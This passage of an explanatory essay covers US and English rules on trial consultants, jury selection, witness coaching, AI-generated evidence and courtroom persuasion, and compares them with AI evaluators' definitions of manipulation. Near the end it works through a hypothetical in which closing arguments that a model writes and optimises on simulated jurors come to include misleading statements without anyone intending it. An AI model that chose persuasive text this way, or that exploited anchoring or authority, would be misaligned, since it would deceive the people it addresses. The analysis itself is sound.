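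Consultants don't need a licence, so the state can't discipline them by taking one away. Lieberman and Bruce Sales suggested licensing in a 2007 book, to guarantee some education and allow sanctions for misconduct. The consultant Gary Giewat objected in a 2008 review of the book that consultants come from fields as different as psychology, theatre and business, and have no common training. That is a good argument against requiring a psychology degree, but a licence could instead depend on following rules of conduct, which people from any of these fields can do.

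The nearest substitute is a voluntary code, which the American Society of Trial Consultants (2025) updated in May 2025. Its enforceable standards say that members must not:

- publish a win-loss record
- knowingly lead a client to place more confidence in a mock jury's results than the research design justifies
- run "push polls", which are surveys with slanted questions meant to change local opinion rather than measure it
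- recommend removing jurors because of race, gender or any other factor that local law forbids
- use deception to obtain information about jurors.

The American Society of Trial Consultants' *Grievance Procedure* (2013) allows anyone to complain about a member, normally within 18 months. A committee of members investigates and may hold a hearing. It would probably just ask a member to correct an advertised win-loss record, but would treat a push poll as more serious. Penalties range from a letter on file to expulsion. But an expelled consultant can keep working, and the code does not bind consultants who never joined.

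A lawyer, who could lose their licence, may also have less control over a consultant whose client is an insurer. According to the code, consultants should work under the lawyer's direction if the lawyer is the client, but under the insurer's authority if the insurer is the client.

### Removing jurors because of race or sex

At James Batson's burglary trial in Kentucky, the prosecutor used peremptory challenges to remove all four Black people from the jury pool. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that removing jurors because of their race violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*. The Court extended the rule to civil trials in 1991, so it applies to both lawyers in Rivera's case.

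The U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to sex in *J.E.B. v. Alabama ex rel. T.B.* (1994). The state had used nine of its ten peremptory challenges to remove men from a paternity trial, and an all-female jury found that the defendant was the child's father.

Lawyers rarely admit to discriminating, so judges follow a three-step test. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) shows how the test works and how it can fail. In 2004 two Black teenagers robbed a grocery store in Mississippi, and one shot and killed the white owner. The state sought the death penalty for the other, Terry Pitchford. The prosecutor used peremptory challenges against four of the five Black prospective jurors.

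1. The side that objects must show some sign of discrimination. Pitchford's lawyer did this by objecting to the four removals.
2. The other side must give a race-neutral reason for each removal. The prosecutor said that one person had returned to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent crimes, and the fourth, like Pitchford, was young, unmarried and a father.
3. The objecting lawyer can argue that these reasons are pretexts, and the judge must decide whether they are. Lawyers usually look for white jurors to whom the same reason applied but whom the prosecutor kept.

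The trial judge called each reason race-neutral and moved on. When Pitchford's lawyer raised the issue again, the judge cut the lawyer off twice. A jury of 11 white people and one Black person, in a county that was about 40 per cent Black, sentenced Pitchford to death. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 that the trial judge had skipped the third step and that Mississippi's highest court had unreasonably blamed Pitchford for not making the argument. The Court did not decide whether the prosecutor had discriminated.

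The third step matters most because almost any lawyer can think of a neutral reason. Counting removals often doesn't help much, especially in civil trials, where each side has few challenges. Suppose Northgate's lawyer removes three people from a panel of 20, four of whom are Black. If she chose at random, she would remove at least one Black person 51 per cent of the time and at least two 9 per cent of the time. A single discriminatory removal would leave no visible pattern, and even removing two Black people would be weak evidence of discrimination.

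Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the 1986 ruling in *Batson*, but warned that prosecutors could still discriminate if they weren't blatant about it. He wanted to abolish peremptory challenges in criminal cases. Coleman complains in *Discrimination in Jury Selection* that state appeal courts have often ignored the promise of *Batson*.

### Stricter rules in Washington and Arizona

In Washington State, a judge can block the removal of a juror without finding that the lawyer discriminated on purpose. The judge asks how the removal would look to an objective observer who knows that unconscious and institutional biases have unfairly kept people off juries. According to *Ethics and Batson*, the state's rule also presumes that some common reasons for removing a juror are invalid, such as that the juror distrusts the police, lives in a high-crime neighbourhood or is close to people with criminal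 convictions. A Washington judge would therefore have presumed that the prosecutor in Pitchford's case gave an invalid reason for removing the two men whose brothers had convictions.

Arizona went further and abolished peremptory challenges from January 2022, in both civil and criminal trials. Lawyers there can still challenge a juror for cause, but they have to persuade the judge. This prevents discriminatory peremptory challenges, but it also leaves some people on the jury whom a lawyer rightly distrusts.

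Diane Wiley, a founder of the National Jury Project, defends peremptory challenges as a fail-safe in her reply to an essay by the law professor Adam Benforado in The Jury Expert. She says some judges will excuse only jurors who declare they can't be fair, which people find hard to say about themselves. If she is right, Arizona's system will work well only when judges ask good questions and take evasive answers seriously.

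### Advice from consultants and software

Federal law still lets lawyers remove prospective jurors because of age, marital status or wealth. The ABA's Model Rule 8.4(g) includes all three among the grounds on which lawyers must not discriminate in their work, but it exempts legitimate advocacy. In July 2025 the ABA's ethics committee concluded in Formal Opinion 517 that a removal that breaks the law on jury selection is not legitimate advocacy, while a lawful one does not violate the rule, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*.

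A lawyer who violates *Batson* commits misconduct only if she knew, or reasonably should have known, that removing the juror was unlawful. A judge's finding of a violation does not by itself prove misconduct, because disciplinary proceedings require stronger proof and the lawyer may be able to explain her decision more fully than she could in court.

That standard also applies when a lawyer follows bad advice. In a summary of the opinion, the lawyer Thomas Spahn notes that a client's orders are no defence. A lawyer may rely on a client's or consultant's reasons after asking questions, if the reasons are sincere and legitimate. Suppose Northgate's consultant recommends removing a Black nurse because nurses sympathise with injured people, but doesn't object to two white nurses on the same panel. The lawyer should realise that the reason may be a pretext.

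A lawyer can't ask a program why it ranked a juror as it did, so the lawyer has to examine how it works. The ABA's formal opinion on discrimination in jury selection says that lawyers who use a program to rank jurors should use due diligence to get a general understanding of its method. It also warns that flaws in a program's training data may cause it to discriminate, according to *Steve Herman Examines ABA's Formal Opinion on Discrimination in Jury Selection*.

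A general understanding of how a program works may not be enough to detect discrimination. Suppose a program has no data on race but flags everyone who expresses distrust of the police, because such people tend to vote against the client. Among prospective jurors, 40 per cent of Black people and 15 per cent of white people express that distrust. On a panel of eight Black and 32 white people, the program will flag about three Black and five white people on average. Black people make up a fifth of the panel but two fifths of those flagged. A lawyer who removed them could truthfully cite their distrust of the police. A federal judge might accept that reason, but Washington's rule presumes it is invalid.

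Lawyers could test for this by running the program on old questionnaires from people whose race they know. With about 50 questionnaires from each group, they would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 40 and 15 per cent. As these lawyers and journalists describe it, the opinion does not clearly require such a test.

The opinion is only advice, and its practical force also varies by state. Herman notes that only some states have adopted a version of the rule. Maryland's version applies to lawyers who "knowingly manifest" bias or prejudice, according to The Daily Record (2025). A lawyer who carelessly trusted a biased program would be harder to discipline under that wording than under the ABA's version, which also covers what a lawyer should have known.

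### Looking jurors up online

Model Rule 3.5 forbids lawyers from communicating privately with jurors or prospective jurors during a case unless the law or a court order allows it. Reading a juror's public posts isn't obviously communication, but some websites show users who has viewed their profile.

Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 466 (2014), lawyers may look at whatever a juror has made public, but may not ask for access to anything private. An automatic notice from a website does not count as a message from the lawyer. The New York City Bar Association had taken a stricter view in 2012. According to NYSBA Inside, the association thought research on a site such as LinkedIn might be improper if the site alerted the juror, because the alert could be intimidating.

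The consultants' code is closer to New York's position. Under the code, viewing a page may count as communication if the consultant knows that the site will notify the juror, and possibly even if the consultant doesn't know. A juror who learns that Northgate's law firm has been reading her profile may feel watched whichever committee is right, so a careful consultant would find out whether a site notifies its users before searching it.

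These rules limit contact with jurors more than they limit what a side can learn about them. In an article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, a vendor offers to use social media, credit checks and public records to profile jurors after they are seated. The lawyer can then tailor arguments to the jurors and avoid upsetting them. *Batson* doesn't restrict this, because it doesn't involve removing a juror. However, a federal law limits the purposes for which anyone may obtain a credit report.

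It is also unclear whether profiling helps much. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personal information barely made the AI models more persuasive. Tailoring is harder for a lawyer, who has to address all the jurors at once.

Rule 3.5 allows lawyers to contact jurors after the trial unless the law or a court forbids it, the juror has refused, or the contact involves deception or harassment. Under the code, consultants should not promise jurors complete confidentiality. Under its guidelines, they should not pretend to be doing general research, but they may describe their purpose broadly and don't have to name the client. A juror could therefore agree to an interview without realising that her answers will help the losing side prepare its next case.

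### Keeping mock and shadow jurors apart from real ones

Someone who has rehearsed Rivera's case as a mock juror should not sit on the real jury. Suppose Northgate recruits 60 mock jurors from a county with 10,000 people eligible for jury service, and the court later calls a random panel of 50. The chance that at least one mock juror is on the panel is

1 − (1 − 60 / 10,000)⁵⁰ = 0.26

or 26 per cent. In a county with 200,000 eligible people, the risk falls to about 1.5 per cent, but if Northgate uses 1,200 online mock jurors from that county, it rises to 26 per cent again. The larger samples that make jury research more precise also make this kind of contamination more likely.

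The code's guidelines advise consultants to avoid recruiting people who might be called for the case. Consultants can also tell mock jurors that, if the court does call them, they should ask to speak privately with the judge and not mention what they know to other prospective jurors. Some federal courts in Colorado and Texas require a party to disclose that it has held a mock jury and to name the participants if they came from the court's jury pool, according to NYSBA Inside. A party that wants to keep the names from its opponent can ask the judge to privately compare them with the list of prospective jurors.

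A shadow jury creates a different risk, because its members spend days in the same building as the real jury. A shadow juror who chatted with a real juror over lunch could reveal which witness the other shadow jurors did not believe. The code has no separate standards for shadow juries, but it forbids consultants from intentionally contacting jurors and advises them to tell the lawyer about accidental contact. A sensible consultant would have shadow jurors use different exits and eat elsewhere, and would interview them each day outside the courthouse.

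### Why the findings stay secret

Northgate's mock-jury report might include findings that the driver seems evasive and that jurors don't believe the company's safety manager. Rivera's lawyer would want to read it, but she probably can't. In the United States, a party can usually withhold material that its lawyers and their helpers prepared for a lawsuit, under a rule called work-product protection. The protection is strongest for anything that reveals the lawyers' own thinking.

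The best-known ruling on consultants is *In re Cendant Corporation Securities Litigation* (2003), from a dispute between Cendant and its former auditor, Ernst & Young. A former Ernst & Young accountant met the firm's lawyers and its trial consultant, Phil McGraw, now better known as the television host Dr. Phil, before testifying. Cendant's lawyers wanted to know what McGraw had told him. A federal appeals court held that McGraw's advice was protected, but allowed limited questions, such as whether the witness had rehearsed his testimony.

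Other courts have been less protective, and NYSBA Inside describes the case law as sparse and mixed. A Texas court let opposing lawyers watch the parts of a practice video where the advice was meant to shape the witness's testimony. In another case, an expert witness had to hand over notes he had taken at a mock trial. Scullion and Carrane therefore recommend keeping witnesses away from mock trials, limiting written reports and having the lawyer hire the consultant. According to the code, a consultant's work is probably not protected if the party hires the consultant directly.

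Work-product protection doesn't stop a client from publishing its research after the case ends. But lawyers who want to keep the research secret have a reason to write down as little as possible, so few forecasts may be left to check.

### Random juries in England and Wales

Consultants have far less to do in English courts. A computer selects people at random from the electoral register, and in a criminal trial the court draws 12 names from those who attend. Parliament abolished the defence's peremptory challenges in 1988. Either side can still challenge a juror for cause, but a lawyer normally needs evidence of bias first and can't question jurors in the hope of finding some. The judge may ask whether any of them knows the defendant or a witness. A judge would almost certainly decide Rivera's claim without a jury, as in nearly all civil cases.

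The English system stops rich defendants from shaping the jury but leaves hidden biases in place. If 10 per cent of the population were strongly biased against a defendant, 72 per cent of random juries would include at least one such person, but only 11 per cent would include three or more. Since an English judge can accept a verdict supported by 10 of 12 jurors, one or two biased jurors may not be able to prevent an acquittal. American criminal trials require a unanimous verdict, so the case for questioning jurors is stronger there because a single biased juror can block any verdict.

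### Whether consultants make trials fairer

Benforado thinks trial consultants are a threat because they understand how people behave in court better than anyone else there. The first consultants tried to remove prejudice from political trials, but today's clients pay to win. A consultant who finds a juror biased in the client's favour has no reason to disclose it. Benforado argues that because only wealthy clients can afford the full service, only they can use it to tilt trials in their favour. He also thinks the profession's code is too general and too weakly enforced to prevent this.

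Wiley replies that consultants are much less powerful than that. Lawyers in most civil cases have only two or three peremptory challenges each, and she says her teams are usually happy to remove most of the people who were against their client from the start. Judges often miss such people because they ask the whole panel whether anyone is prejudiced. Consultants have taught lawyers to ask open-ended questions instead, and have helped challenge jury pools that excluded Black and Native American people. Wiley accepts that access is unequal, but points out that rich clients can also buy better lawyers, investigators and expert witnesses.

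Wiley and Benforado can both be right, because a consultant's effect depends on whether the other side has one. If both sides have equally good consultants, neither gains much and the jury has fewer people strongly biased toward either side, as Wiley says. The process works as Benforado fears when only one side can afford a consultant.

Wiley wants courts to appoint consultants for poor defendants more often. Benforado doubts that this would bring equality, since the rich would still hire the best consultants and prosecutors would soon want their own. He opposes banning consultants because that would waste their knowledge. He proposes ending partisan consulting and creating a neutral "trial integrity unit" within the courts to choose juries and check evidence for known psychological biases. Lawyers would lose their role in jury selection and their peremptory challenges.

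Wiley objects that officials would never know a case well enough to recognise which biases matter. Two other consultants, Jason Barnes and Brian Patterson, say that the judge already serves as a court's trial integrity unit but needs better training. A court could test the disagreement by having neutral officials and the parties' own consultants separately rate the same prospective jurors, then asking the prospective jurors to judge a recorded version of the case. If the officials identified biased jurors about as well as the consultants did, Wiley's main objection would be much weaker, and poor defendants would no longer need to find their own consultant.

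## Rules on what jurors may be told and shown

Once a court has seated a jury, American rules don't limit how persuasive either side's arguments may be. They restrict falsehoods, certain appeals and certain kinds of evidence, and leave the other side to answer everything else.

In criminal cases, the defence has a right to answer the prosecution. In *Herring v. New York* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges in trials without a jury refuse to hear the defence's closing argument. Judges may still limit how long each side speaks. Such a limit would deny an AI advocate the advantage in length that models had over the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

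### False statements and personal opinions

Under Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement to a court or offer evidence she knows is false. If she learns later that her own witness lied about something important, she has to correct it, and must tell the judge if nothing else works. In *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), a man who had stabbed someone claimed self-defence. He first told his lawyer he had not seen a gun, then decided to testify that he had seen "something metallic", because he thought he would lose otherwise. The lawyer warned that he would tell the court, so the man left the detail out. The jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court held that the lawyer had not violated his right to a defence.

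The rule applies only when a lawyer knows that evidence is false. If Northgate's lawyer suspects that the driver is wrong about the traffic light, she may still let him testify and leave Rivera's lawyer to expose any mistake.

Model Rule 3.4 also restricts sincere statements. A lawyer must not mention anything she has no reason to think the evidence will support, or give her own opinion about who is telling the truth or who should win. In *United States v. Young* (1985), a defence lawyer told jurors that nobody in the courtroom, including the prosecutors, thought his client had meant to commit fraud. The prosecutor replied that he did think so. The Supreme Court said both lawyers had behaved improperly, but let the conviction stand. The Court was concerned that jurors might trust the government's opinion over their own, or assume that the prosecutor knew of evidence they had not heard.

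A court can also set aside a verdict if the winning lawyer made unsupported claims. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, cites a New York case in which the defence lawyer argued without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The court set aside the judgment for the defendant.

### Asking jurors to imagine being the victim

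Rivera's lawyer may ask jurors what two years of pain are worth, but in most American courts she may not ask how much they would want for suffering it themselves. Lawyers call this a "golden rule" argument, and judges forbid it because it invites jurors, who are supposed to be neutral, to decide as if they were a party. Courts disagree about whether the ban also applies to arguments about who was at fault. In *Caudle v. District of Columbia* (2013), a federal appeals court decided that it does. The court ordered a new trial in a retaliation case that police officers had won after their lawyer repeatedly asked jurors to imagine themselves in the officers' position.

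The two similar-sounding questions about Rivera's pain can lead to very different awards. In *Framing the Jury* (1995), McCaffery, Kahneman and Spitzer asked some mock jurors what would make an injured person whole, and others what the person would have demanded beforehand to accept the injury. The second question roughly doubled the awards. That question is not quite a golden rule argument, since it asks about the victim's price rather than the juror's, but the result suggests that judges have reason to care how lawyers ask for money.

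### The reptile strategy

In 2009 the trial consultant David Ball and the lawyer Don Keenan published *Reptile*, a manual for lawyers who represent injured people. They argued that jurors protect themselves when they sense danger, and that a lawyer can trigger this reaction by presenting the defendant's conduct as a threat to the whole community. They attributed the reaction to a primitive "reptile" part of the brain. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned that theory of the brain, but the tactic could still work.

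Before trial, Rivera's lawyer might first ask Northgate's safety manager whether a delivery company must never needlessly endanger the public, a question he would find hard to answer with a no. She would then get him to agree that drivers must watch for cyclists and that people die when companies ignore safety rules. In closing, she would tell jurors that Northgate broke a rule that protects everyone, and that their verdict will decide how safe the town's streets are.

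Defence lawyers object that the "reptile" argument amounts to a golden rule argument, because each juror is one of the people in danger. They also say it misstates the law, which usually requires reasonable care, not the removal of every avoidable risk. But safety rules are often relevant to whether a company was careless, so judges have often refused to ban "reptile" tactics outright before trial and have instead ruled on particular questions and remarks.

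*Regalado v. Callaghan* (2016) was a California case about a worker hurt in an explosion. The appeals court said that the worker's lawyer should not have told jurors that their verdict would affect the community and that they were keeping it safe. But the worker kept his award, because the defence had not objected in time and the court did not think the remarks had changed the result.

Large verdicts won by lawyers who use the method are no better evidence for it than a consultant's win rate, though the book's promoters cite them. Some jurors probably welcome such appeals. In data that Scullion and Carrane cite in NYSBA Inside, about a third of jurors agreed that juries should send a message to corporations, though few agreed strongly. A third disagreed and a third had no view.

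### Evidence that invites the wrong kind of decision

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or certain other harms substantially outweighs its value as proof. The official note to the rule defines *unfair* prejudice as a tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one, so evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it damages a party's case. The word "substantially" tilts the balance towards letting jurors see the evidence.

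In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors charged a man with having a gun after an earlier conviction for a serious crime. He offered to admit the conviction so that the jury would not learn it was for a violent assault. The trial judge let the prosecutors name the crime anyway. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the judge was wrong to allow this, because naming the crime added almost nothing to the proof and might lead jurors to convict him for being violent.

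The Court said that prosecutors can normally prove a case with vivid evidence even when the defendant offers a bare admission instead. "A syllogism is not a story," it wrote. Pennington and Hastie's experiments suggest that stories can change many verdicts, and the Court treated this influence as a legitimate part of proving a case.

Rule 403 can also stop a party from raising general doubt. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), another case that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites, a defendant wanted to show jurors how easily anyone can fake a text message, but he had nothing to connect this to the messages in his own case. The trial judge refused to allow it, and an appeals court agreed with the judge.

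When jurors hear something they should not have, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. In 2006, Steblay and colleagues pooled experiments on such instructions and found that inadmissible evidence still influenced mock jurors' verdicts. Lawyers therefore have good reason to ask the judge to rule on whether evidence is admissible before the jury comes in.

### Preparing and coaching witnesses

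American lawyers may rehearse their witnesses. In Formal Opinion 508 (2023), the ABA's ethics committee says that a lawyer may go over likely questions, practise cross-examination, advise a witness on demeanour, and suggest words that make the witness's meaning clearer. The lawyer may not signal to the witness during testimony or tell them to say anything false. The committee was particularly concerned about remote hearings, where a lawyer can secretly message a witness.

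Suppose Northgate's driver says in rehearsal that he "gunned it" through the junction. His lawyer may suggest "accelerated", if that is what he means, but she may not tell him to call the light amber when he remembers red. A harder case is a lawyer who truthfully explains, before asking what he saw, that the company will lose if the light was red, because he then knows which answer would help.

Even an innocent change of wording can affect what people remember. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "contacted" each other. People asked about cars that "smashed" gave estimates about nine miles an hour higher than those asked about cars that "contacted" each other. If a lawyer's wording can affect a witness in the same way, an honest witness may give altered testimony without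 knowing it, and cross-examination is unlikely to reveal the change.

England and Wales have stricter rules for this reason. *R v Momodou* (2005) arose from disorder at an immigration detention centre, whose operator had arranged training for staff who might testify. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions but said that nobody may train or coach witnesses for a criminal trial, because even an honest witness might unconsciously adjust an account after learning where it differed from other people's. Witnesses may still visit a courtroom and learn how cross-examination works, preferably from someone who knows nothing about the case. The barristers' code of conduct forbids rehearsing a witness's evidence in both civil and criminal cases, so a barrister could not have run even the five-minute rehearsal that the American consultant in Lat's story cut short.

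American practitioners also have practical reasons for restraint in preparing witnesses. Scullion and Carrane warn that scripted answers often backfire when a nervous witness blurts out that he is not supposed to use a certain word. They add that jurors who learn a witness was prepared are not surprised and typically not cynical about it.

### Material made with AI

The ABA's ethics committee addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies lawyers' existing duties to the new tools. Lawyers must understand a tool well enough to use it competently, protect clients' confidential information, and check the output for errors such as citations to nonexistent cases. A lawyer remains responsible for a false statement in a closing argument even if a model wrote it. The opinion doesn't limit how persuasive a model's writing may be.

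If Northgate's lawyer used AI to animate the collision, Federal Rule of Evidence 107 would apply. The rule, in effect since December 2024, covers illustrative aids, which help jurors understand evidence or argument but are not evidence themselves. The judge weighs how much the aid helps against the dangers of prejudice, confusion and delay, much as under Rule 403. Jurors normally can't take the aid into the jury room unless every party agrees or the judge finds good cause. These limits give some protection against a polished animation that makes the collision look more certain than the testimony does, although jurors will still remember what they saw.

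Software that works out what happened raises a different problem. Suppose an AI program estimates the van's speed from blurred camera footage, and the technician who presents the result knows only how to run the program. A human expert would have to show that her methods were reliable, but it is unclear whether the technician must do the same, since he offers no opinion of his own.

Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. Under the latest draft, a party offering an AI's output would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice. The draft's official note also suggests judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

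Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, on machine-generated evidence, may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commentators said there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not send it forward, which put the rule more than three years away at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee then scheduled an October symposium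 to consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which it is holding in reserve. Under it, Northgate could demand an inquiry into Rivera's phone video only if it had enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the video with AI. Rivera would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts usually apply. OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could become a serious problem for courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The committee has seen little sign of the problem so far, and only 15 judges in a survey of the federal courts reported having dealt with it.

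Neither draft applies to a closing argument that a model wrote, because an argument is not evidence.

### The likeness of Christopher Pelkey

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At his sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court in his voice, using words she had written. The likeness explained that AI had recreated it, but also called the video "a true representation" of Pelkey, and it forgave Horcasitas. Wales said the family's goal was "to make the judge cry", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). Horcasitas's lawyer said nobody had warned the defence about the video, the television station KVIA reported.

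Judge Todd Lang praised the video and said the forgiveness felt genuine. He then imposed ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had sought (ABA Journal, *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*). Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts, saw no major legal or ethical problem at the time. She told NPR that the video's impact was limited because a judge, not a jury, watched it and because it was not formally evidence (OPB, *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*, 2025).

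The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed, and on 30 September 2026 it upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). The judges compared the video with photographs from an earlier case, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The photographs had come close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded something that happened, whereas the video showed Pelkey expressing thoughts that his sister had imagined for him, and "no disclaimer could cure that error".

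*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that the court found the video carried "undue emotional weight", but that phrase came from Horcasitas's argument. The court's own reasoning, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is mostly about authenticity. The court did not object to real footage of Pelkey in the same video, and Wales says she is prepared to read the script aloud at the new hearing. The ruling therefore restricts how the message can be delivered but not its content.

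Nobody can tell how much the video affected the sentence. The likeness spoke of forgiveness, yet the judge gave the longest term available. Perhaps the video made Pelkey's death seem a greater loss, or the judge would have chosen the same term without it. The new hearing won't settle this, because Gault reports that it will have the same judge, who has already seen the video. The court didn't need to measure the effect, because it found that the video had played some role and that relying on it was fundamentally unfair.

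The case also shows how much these rules depend on the opposing lawyer objecting. Horcasitas's side did not object at the hearing, so the appeals court could step in only for a fundamental error. If the video had been a little less troubling, the court might have left the sentence in place.

### Arguments tuned on simulated jurors

A judge might well refuse to let an AI speak for a party. In 2025, KVIA reported, a New York appellate judge quickly stopped a litigant's AI avatar from arguing his case, though the litigant had not told the court beforehand that the speaker wasn't a real person. But a human lawyer can read out a closing argument that a model wrote, tested on thousands of simulated jurors and rewrote until it stopped improving. No rule described here addresses that process. The lawyer must protect her client's confidential information and check what the closing says, but she doesn't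 have to tell the jury how it was produced.

Existing rules on honesty may work less well for such an argument, because they depend heavily on what the lawyer knows. Suppose a model writes 100 closings for Northgate, and their effects on simulated jurors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Five of the closings contain a misleading statement, which adds 2 points to their effect on average. The closing with the largest effect will then be misleading about a third of the time. Nobody set out to deceive the jury, and the lawyer may not notice the statement.

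A careful check against the trial record would catch a misquotation, though it might miss a true but misleading statement. The same search could also find wordings that have the effect of a golden rule argument without its familiar phrases, and judges might not recognise them.

Courts could require lawyers to disclose any testing of arguments on simulated jurors, or to give the other side access to the same tools. The case for such a rule is weak at present. Lawyers have long used human mock jurors to refine their arguments, and courts generally let them keep the results secret. Also, no one has shown that simulated jurors can identify the closing argument that works best on real people. A more modest safeguard would be for someone who hasn't seen the scores to check every factual statement in the highest-scoring draft before the lawyer delivers it.

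### Courtroom limits and the evaluators' definition of manipulation

Like the courts, AI evaluators don't object to persuasion itself. Akbulut and colleagues separate rational persuasion from manipulation, which includes exploiting mental shortcuts and misrepresenting information. Courts and AI evaluators both set limits on lying, but their other limits differ.

| Tactic | In an American courtroom | Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition |
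|---|---|---|
| Stating something known to be false | Forbidden | Manipulation |
| Telling the evidence as a clear story | Allowed | Rational persuasion, if the story is accurate |
| Saying "I believe my client" and meaning it | Forbidden | Probably not manipulation |
| Naming a huge sum to pull the award upwards | Usually allowed | Manipulation, if the aim is to exploit anchoring |
| Warning jurors that their own community is in danger | Often improper | Depends on whether the danger is real and relevant |
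| Hiding whose side the speaker is on | Hardly possible, since jurors know | Manipulation |

Anchoring is the most awkward case for the courts, because most American judges let lawyers name a figure for pain and suffering even though the figure is known to affect awards. The judges assume that the other lawyer will attack the figure and that jurors will discuss it. A chatbot user who hears an inflated price has no opposing lawyer to challenge it and no fellow jurors to discuss it with, so evaluators have good reason to be stricter about anchoring than judges are.

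Courts ban lawyers from vouching because jurors may defer to a lawyer's authority instead of weighing the evidence. A model that says it is confident in an investment could lead a user to defer to it in the same way, even if the statement is accurate and would not count as manipulative.

Courts and evaluators must also decide whether a tactic is wrong in itself or only when it works. Akbulut and colleagues call these process harm and outcome harm, and measure both. A lawyer who lies to a jury breaks the professional rules even if no juror believes her. Appeals courts usually also ask whether the misconduct made the trial unfair, which is why the prosecutor in *Young* and the plaintiff's lawyer in *Regalado* kept their verdicts. The European Union's AI Act is closer to the appeals courts' approach. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 prohibits manipulative AI practices only when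 they cause significant harm or are likely to. A regulator applying it therefore needs evidence about effects on people, whereas a judge can stop an improper argument as it is being made, without such evidence.
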